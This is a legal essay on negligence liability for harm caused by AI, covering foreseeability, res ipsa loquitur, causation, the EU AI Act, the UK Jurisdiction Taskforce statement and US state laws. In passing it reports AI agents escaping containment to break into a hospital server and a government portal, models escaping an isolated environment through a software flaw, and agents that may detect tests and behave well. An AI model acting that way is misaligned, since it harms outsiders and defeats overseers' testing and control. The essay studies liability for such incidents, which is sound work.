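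Two recent articles favour a broad test of whether harm from AI was foreseeable. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) proposes that American courts treat injuries caused by autonomous agents' misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable. A claimant would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular sequence of events. Maarten Herbosch's *Liability of AI Agents* (2025), as Abungu summarises it, similarly argues that a defendant can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user. Because AI makes mistakes in surprising ways, Herbosch wants targeted refinements to negligence law, but sees no need to replace it.

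Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury and agents that work with little or no human oversight. It would mainly change the duty stage in states where judges still decide whether a duty exists by closely examining whether the particular harm was foreseeable. Courts would still examine the facts in detail at the breach and proximate cause stages, so that developers are not liable for every strange accident. The proposal would make little difference where courts already presume a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The family in the hospital case would reach the breach stage with or without it, and would still have to show what the laboratory should have done.

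Abungu argues that advanced AI does not have to be opaque and unpredictable. Developers make "abstraction choices" that favour accuracy and efficiency over systems people can interpret and predict, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. This is one of Abungu's main arguments, and it applies only to developers. The haulage firm made none of those choices. It may have been careless in buying a system it could not evaluate, but that is a separate complaint. OpenAI made the design choices and also ran the agent, so the argument applies to it fully.

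The argument has a weakness even against developers. No one currently knows how to build a fully understandable model that is as capable as the leading ones, so developers of the leading models could not have chosen a transparent version. They could have built something less capable, given it less freedom, or waited. Abungu's point about giving up direct control is more persuasive than the point about interpretability, because OpenAI could have chosen not to give an internal agent access to the live internet.

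Herbosch's argument also applies to deployers, since it refers to what a reasonable user could foresee. That standard seems right for the scope of liability, but it would be a harsh test of breach, because anyone who has used AI can foresee that it might somehow cause harm.

The best way to decide how specific a laboratory's knowledge must be is to look at the precaution the claimant says was missing. OpenAI says that it now blocks live internet access in the relevant research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. That precaution would stop an agent from getting into a hospital, a government portal or a power company, so a laboratory needs only general knowledge of the danger to have reason to take it. By contrast, a laboratory would have no reason to build a filter that stops agents submitting one type of police or tax form until it had some sign that agents might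 submit such forms. The dye in *Roe* was like the filter, because it was useful only to someone who suspected that cracks could be invisible.

Judges may still disagree. Abungu cites work by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who note that it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury involving AI was foreseeable. A laboratory would be unwise to plan its precautions on the assumption that a judge will prefer the narrow description.

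### Inferring carelessness from misbehaviour

The family might not know which precaution to name, because the laboratory holds all the records. Courts have sometimes helped such claimants since *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He could not say what the workers had done wrong. The judges thought that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and that the owner had to show otherwise.

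This became the best-known example of *res ipsa loquitur*, the principle the patients used in *Roe*. The traditional American form requires that the accident suggests carelessness, that the defendant had exclusive control of its cause, and that the claimant was not to blame. Courts developed a similar rule for defective products. If a new car's steering locks on a straight road and nothing else explains it, a jury may infer that the car was defective, even if the claimant cannot identify the faulty part.

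Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring this "malfunction doctrine" into negligence law for AI models. It would apply when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or when it clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The claimant could then put the claim to a jury without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful, as the jury in *Sweeney* found that the X-ray specialist had been.

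An agent that gets into a government portal is a good candidate for the first situation, since a person who did the same thing deliberately might be committing a crime. The proposal is also practical because it gives a laboratory a strong reason to produce its test results and explain its precautions, information that the claimant lacks.

Misbehaviour is good evidence of carelessness only if careful laboratories have much less of it. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful, and that careless ones have ten serious incidents per million agent runs while careful ones have two. Ten of every twelve incidents then come from careless laboratories, and a jury would be right to suspect carelessness. If careful laboratories have eight incidents per million, the share falls to ten in eighteen, barely more than half. Nobody has good figures for either group. X-ray burns became stronger evidence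 of negligence between *Sweeney* and *Lewis* because careful operators had learned how to avoid them.

A jury might have better grounds to infer carelessness from the misbehaviour reaching an outsider than from the misbehaviour itself. Present training methods may be unable to remove every reckless tendency from a model, but keeping an experimental agent off the live internet is much easier. If an agent gets into an outsider's server, poor containment is therefore a likely explanation. That explanation is weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion, because those models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI could argue that the same thing might have happened to a careful laboratory.

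The doctrine is harder to use against an ordinary deployer. When the light at the haulage yard turns green in front of a cyclist, the fault may lie with the developer's model or with the firm's dirty camera, and neither company has exclusive control. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The Supreme Court of California required all of them to explain themselves. Courts have seldom extended that decision far beyond operating theatres, but the cyclist has a similar problem. She can avoid it if the firm omitted an obvious precaution, such as having someone check the road.

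### Whether more testing would have prevented the harm

Even if a court infers that the laboratory was careless, the family must show that the carelessness caused the death. If they claim that the laboratory tested its agent too little, they must show that more testing would probably have exposed the behaviour and that the laboratory would then have acted to address it.

The first step is particularly hard for hidden behaviour, because a court usually requires proof that something is more likely than not. If a further month of testing would have had a 30% chance of exposing the fault, it might have been well worth the money and the laboratory might have been careless to skip it, but neither the family nor any other victim of the fault could prove causation. Strictly applied, the rule removes liability for omitting any test that is more likely to miss a fault than find it, which probably includes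 many tests for rare behaviour. Judge Calabresi's approach in *Zuchowicz* would soften the rule by letting a jury infer causation when the harm is of the kind that made the omission careless.

Running the missing test after the accident may not settle the matter. The gate system would probably behave the same way for an expert witness, but a general-purpose agent might detect the test and behave well. The expert would then have shown that the test could not expose the harmful behaviour, which helps the laboratory.

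Anthropic is using a more promising method to investigate its own incidents, in which it reruns the model with targeted changes to the environment and compares what the model does. Laboratories use the results to learn why an incident happened, but a court could also use them to judge whether a precaution would have worked. If an agent broke into the server in 60 of 100 reruns under the original instructions, but in only 3 of 100 when the instructions expressly put outside systems off limits, the family would have good evidence that the missing instruction mattered.

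The second step depends on what the laboratory would have done with a bad result. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a laboratory may act on what it finds. However, staff at Anthropic mistook some real alarms for false ones, which shows that staff sometimes overlook what a laboratory finds.

The family would usually do better to complain about containment or monitoring. An agent with access only to stored web pages cannot get into a hospital's server, whatever its tendencies, so causation is easy to prove. A complaint about monitoring is nearly as good if the monitoring would have been fast enough to prevent the harm. OpenAI has stated that its current systems would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted its staff for urgent review, and Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they happen. Both improvements came after the incidents,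 so an American court would probably exclude evidence of them unless the laboratory claimed that such precautions had been impracticable. A claimant could also point out that Anthropic was monitoring some of its high-risk evaluations in real time before the July disclosures.

For all of this, the family needs the laboratory's records: the transcript of what the agent did, the version of the model that did it, and the instructions it had. In August, Anthropic could identify an incident from January because it still had the transcript. A laboratory that routinely deletes such records after a month would be safer from such lawsuits, unless a court treated the deletion as careless or let the jury assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the laboratory.

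## Written rules on what deployers must know

In the older cases, judges decided after an accident what a careful user should have known. Legislators and lawyers have begun writing some of the answers in advance. The two texts that go furthest, both from July 2026, are the European Union's AI Act, which the EU had just amended, and a Legal Statement on how English law treats harm caused by AI. The Act binds deployers in the EU. English judges are likely to read the Statement, but it has no binding force.

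### The understanding the AI Act requires

The 2024 Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

Article 4 applies to every kind of AI system. It originally required deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who operate AI for them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended version, which requires deployers only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", not to guarantee any particular level in any individual. AI literacy means the "skills, knowledge and understanding" people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be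 aware of its risks and possible harms. A yard manager could have all of these without knowing how a camera system recognises a bicycle.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the official reason for the change, that the stricter duty did not suit every deployer and weighed heavily on smaller firms. This reason concerns the cost of compliance, not how much a lorry driver needs to know about when to distrust a green light. A court hearing a negligence claim therefore has little reason to lower its expectations.

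The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which gave guidance on Article 4 before it was amended, warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The advice is still sensible. George McGee, for example, knew his responsibilities as a driver and still trusted Autopilot too much.

The more detailed articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions that let deployers "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state how accurate the system was in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or endanger people. They must cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Deployers are therefore always entitled to know how the system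 behaves, but they get help understanding the reasons for an output only if the system can provide it.

Instructions can be accurate and still mislead a deployer whose circumstances differ from the developer's. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants who write in their first language and 12% of those who write in a second. If one in ten of the qualified applicants in the developer's tests wrote in a second language, the tool wrongly rejected 3% overall. At a firm where half do, it would wrongly reject 7%. Article 13 requires separate figures for particular groups "when appropriate", as they clearly would be here, but only the firm knows who applies to it.

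Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The word "relevant" limits how much they need to understand. For example, a radiologist using a tool to detect bleeds needs to know which ones it tends to miss, but not how well it reads chest scans.

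Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Authority is easy to overlook, but a clerk who understands a hiring tool perfectly is still a poor safeguard if her manager reprimands her whenever she overrules it. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Negligence law treats notice of a risk in much the same way.

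Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test the system in its own conditions before relying on it. A hospital might comply by reading the supplier's accuracy figures and then watching for mistakes, without first running the tool on 300 of its own scans. Some patients might then be harmed before the monitoring picked up a problem with the older scanner.

### Which deployers the Act covers

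Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So in December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the four that applies to a European hospital using AI to read scans.

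If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private firm that buys a hiring tool in 2026 could in theory use it for years without coming under Article 26, but developers change AI products so often that the exemption may not last long.

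The Act's high-risk list leaves out many familiar uses of AI, including an airline's customer service chatbot and a coding agent like the one PocketOS used. It covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps lawyers do so. It also covers safety components used in managing road traffic, though a court might well decide that one firm's yard gate does not qualify. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it may not cover an experimental agent like the one that got into the Medicare portal.

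A deployer can take on the much heavier duties of a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by giving a high-risk purpose to one that is not high-risk. The university that retrained a model to diagnose rare diseases could become a provider this way. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then tell the deployer about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk.

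### The British Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group, backed by the Ministry of Justice, that promotes the use of English law for new technology. It published its Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), on 7 July 2026. Six barristers drafted it with advice from a wider group of experts. The Statement covers only harm that nobody intended.

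The Statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the drafters had three difficulties in mind: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the January 2026 draft explained "autonomous" as able to generate outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. The definition is therefore very close to that of an opaque system. A payroll program that follows fixed rules would fall outside it, even if it were sold as AI.

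The Statement applies the existing standard of care to AI. A deployer must do what a reasonable person in its position would do, and a professional must act as a responsible body of the profession would, as in *Bolam*. Courts would look at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested the system. Professionals risk a finding of negligence if they do not investigate a system before using it, particularly a new one or one from an untested supplier, or if they do not check that it suits the task or oversee its outputs. They may also be at fault if they do not tell clients they have used AI, or if they put confidential information into an insecure system.

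Anyone who uses AI to provide services should also have a "sufficient understanding" of it, which leaves open how much is sufficient. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists not understanding the technology's limitations as a possible failing. Knowing those limitations means knowing how the system behaves. The January draft set a slightly higher standard, that a professional be able to explain to a client, at least in broad terms, how the system would work. A solicitor could probably do this by saying that the tool composes plausible text from patterns in its training material and may therefore invent cases. This explanation requires a little knowledge of the mechanism, and it is useful because the client learns what could go wrong.

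According to HSF Kramer, the drafters accepted that investigating and monitoring an autonomous system may be easier to recommend than to do. They expected courts to accept in some cases that there is a limit to what a professional can find out, and to decide in others that the professional should not have used AI at all. They said only that the choice would depend on context. The older cases suggest looking at what happens if the system is wrong and what else could prevent harm. A solicitor who uses an opaque tool to decide which documents to read first can know fairly little about it, provided that somebody eventually reads the rest, but a hospital needs to know much more if it sends patients home solely because such a tool found nothing.

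### Liability for not using AI

A professional may also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have done so. Mills & Reeve give the Statement's three examples:

- a radiologist who does without a highly effective system for finding tumours that was available at reasonable cost
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large number of similar transactions
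- a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who never advises a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

A&O Shearman find this surprising, because one might expect professionals to use their own judgment when choosing between suitable tools. The *Bolam* test already gives that judgment a lot of protection. A radiologist who reads scans unaided is not negligent as long as a responsible group of radiologists still does the same and can defend it. The Statement's example therefore describes a later stage, when hardly anyone could defend working without the tool. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was at a similar stage with radio.

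The radiologist example also blames someone who may have had little say in whether a scan-reading system was available. Hospitals buy these systems, and most radiologists can only ask for one. The solicitor's duty is more realistic because it requires advice that any solicitor can give.

This part of the Statement does not excuse a deployer's careless adoption. Nobody is at fault for ignoring the tumour system unless it is highly effective, and a hospital needs evidence of the system's performance to know whether it is that effective.

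### Autonomous acts and hospital patients

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Statement's conclusion that a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Taken alone, that would make the haulage firm liable for almost any malfunction, however careful it had been.

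But the passage belongs to the discussion of causation, which concerns whether an AI system's unexpected act breaks the link between someone's carelessness and the harm. The drafters kept the general rule that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The cyclist must therefore still identify a precaution that the firm should have taken. Once she has, the firm cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted on its own, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. The reference to a kind of act is also consistent with *Hughes*, the paraffin lamp case.

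The Statement is stricter about hospitals. An NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it remains responsible for their care even if it gives the work to somebody else. According to A&O Shearman, the Statement says a trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if the trust itself had taken every reasonable step. The trust could then ask a court to make the developer contribute. If that is right, understanding the tool would help a trust prevent harm but might not protect it from claims by patients who are harmed.

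A trust might reply by citing *Davie*, in which the House of Lords held that an employer had done enough by buying a tool from a reputable supplier, even though an employer's duty to its workers is also non-delegable. The patient's best reply is that a scan-reading system does part of a radiologist's job, so it is more like a visiting doctor than a purchased tool. No English court has yet had to decide which comparison fits AI.

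### When breaking a rule counts as negligence

Breaking a statute does not automatically make someone liable to everyone who is later hurt. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the order was meant to stop disease spreading between animals.

American courts apply a similar test. Under section 14 of the third Restatement, people are negligent if, without excuse, they violate a statute designed to prevent the type of accident they cause and to protect a group that includes the victim. The classic example is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which a man drove a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required, and a car hit it. Judge Cardozo held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it, but that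 it mattered only if it caused the crash. In California, courts presume that a defendant who violated a statute was negligent, but the defendant can rebut this. Some states treat certain violations only as evidence of negligence.

English law allows a separate claim for breach of statutory duty only if Parliament meant to let individuals sue. Mrs Baker brought such a claim under the Factories Act. In 2013 Parliament abolished most of these claims for workplace safety rules, so an injured employee now usually has to prove negligence, and the rules are evidence of what the employer should have done. A statute gives the Highway Code a similar status. Breaking it does not by itself make a driver liable, but either side in a lawsuit may rely on it. Parliament has not given that status to any guidance on AI.

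In EU countries, national law determines the consequences of breaching the AI Act. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, for example, allows people to claim damages from someone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect them, so German judges may have to decide whether Article 26 is such a law. Claims under Article 4 have poor prospects. The Commission mentioned in 2025 that individuals might sue over it, but according to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), the Commission also conceded that the Act creates no right to compensation. Cabral (2025) expects claimants to struggle to prove damage and causation. The cyclist would have to show that better training would have made the driver look. Since July 2026 she would also struggle to prove a breach, because a firm that gave its staff a one-hour course can say that it took measures.

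The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped such claimants. It would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases where a deployer of a high-risk system had carelessly ignored the instructions or failed to monitor the system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

British and American courts do not have to apply the EU's rules to local firms, but they can use them as guidance, as the judges in the Staten Island ferry case did with a regulation that did not cover the ferry. If thousands of European firms start keeping six months of logs, a firm elsewhere will struggle to argue that doing so was impractical.

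Records matter in English law even when no statute requires them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), about a seaman's deafness, the employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty has deprived the claimant of evidence risks the judge deciding the facts against it. A&O Shearman report that the UKJT expects courts to treat missing AI records in a similar way. This would help the cyclist with one of her hardest problems, because if the haulage firm carelessly skipped the rain trial, a judge could interpret the remaining evidence of how the system behaves in rain generously in her favour.

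### When following the rules is not enough

Complying with a statute is evidence of care, but seldom a complete defence. In *Bux v Slough Metals* (1973), molten metal splashed a foundry worker and blinded him in one eye. His employer had supplied suitable goggles, as the regulations required, but he had stopped wearing them because they misted up. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was still negligent because it had not firmly instructed him to wear them or supervised him. His damages were reduced by 40% for his own carelessness. A haulage firm that gives its drivers an AI literacy course but never checks whether they look before pulling out is in much the same position as the foundry.

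Section 16 of the third Restatement has the same rule for the United States. Legislators write for thousands of businesses and usually set a minimum, whereas a court considers the facts of one case. The AI Act also leaves room for that rule, since Article 26 preserves deployers' other obligations under national law. A court in an EU country applying national negligence rules could therefore find a hospital careless for not testing its tool locally, even if the hospital complied with Article 26.

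Official rules give the most protection when an authority has considered the specific risk and decided how much of it is acceptable. The noise limit in *Baker* was such a rule, but the AI Act sets no equivalent figure. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to declare that level. A deployer that has complied can prove that it followed a procedure, but not that any authority judged its error rate acceptable.

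Legislation does sometimes block negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a heart catheter's maker under state law over a design and label that federal regulators had specifically approved. That protection is for manufacturers and would not excuse a hospital for using an approved device carelessly.

### American state laws

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still produce evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A Californian haulage firm could therefore argue that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed the problem with rain, but not that the system turned the light green on its own. That second argument was already weak, and Air Canada lost when it tried a similar one about its chatbot.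 Barring it shifts attention to what the firm knew or could have found out.

Colorado's 2024 AI law tried to define reasonable care. It would have required deployers of systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A deployer would have been presumed to have done so if it ran a risk-management programme, assessed the system's impact every year and gave the required notices. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, due to apply from January 2027, drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. Colorado deployers will therefore have to tell people more about their systems, even though they will have less of a statutory duty to investigate them. An explanation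 may still give a rejected applicant the first useful evidence for a lawsuit.

Other laws let deployers find out more. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise how they assessed the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Publication makes it harder for a sophisticated deployer to plead ignorance. A small firm could still rely on *Baker*, and an assessment of catastrophic risk would have given it very little information about a yard gate.

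### Whether existing law is enough

The UKJT concluded that English judges can deal with AI by extending existing principles case by case, without special legislation. Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group, agrees in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* but lists uncertainties that the Statement acknowledges. The hardest of these involve highly autonomous systems and proving causation when an AI system's decisions are opaque. English product liability law, which the Law Commission is reviewing, also largely doesn't cover pure software.

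The UKJT's job is to promote English law, so it was likely to conclude that English law works, but the history of boilers, radar and X-rays supports that conclusion. The Statement "is not intended to be legal advice", as Mills & Reeve quote, and no court has to follow it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. However, the cryptoassets statement answered a question of law, whether someone can own a bitcoin. A general statement will help judges less in deciding how much a hospital should know about a scanning tool, because that depends on facts that change every few months.

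Parliamentarians have been much less satisfied. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A Commons committee published another report, *Guardrails for growth*, in November.

The Joint Committee and the UKJT were partly answering different questions. The UKJT considered whether a judge could decide a claim about AI once somebody had brought it. The Joint Committee was also concerned with people who never find out that an AI system affected them, and so never sue. Many of its examples involve police, prisons and personal data, whereas the Statement doesn't cover data protection or the use of AI by public authorities. English law could be able to decide the cyclist's case and still not help a worker whom an AI system wrongly picked out for disciplinary action.

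In the United States, the American Law Institute has been working since 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University as the lead drafter. Like the Restatements, the finished principles will not bind courts but could eventually influence them.

The Joint Committee's main complaint about liability is that large developers can pass it on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks. The UKJT's analysis may add to the pressure on deployers, because under it developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for uses they could not foresee. A&O Shearman describe the businesses that build on those models as a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but unable to recover from their suppliers. The Joint Committee is right about hidden behaviours, which a haulage firm has almost no means of discovering. Its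 complaint is less convincing for ordinary failures at a particular site, because the developer has not seen the conditions there, such as the firm's gate in the rain.
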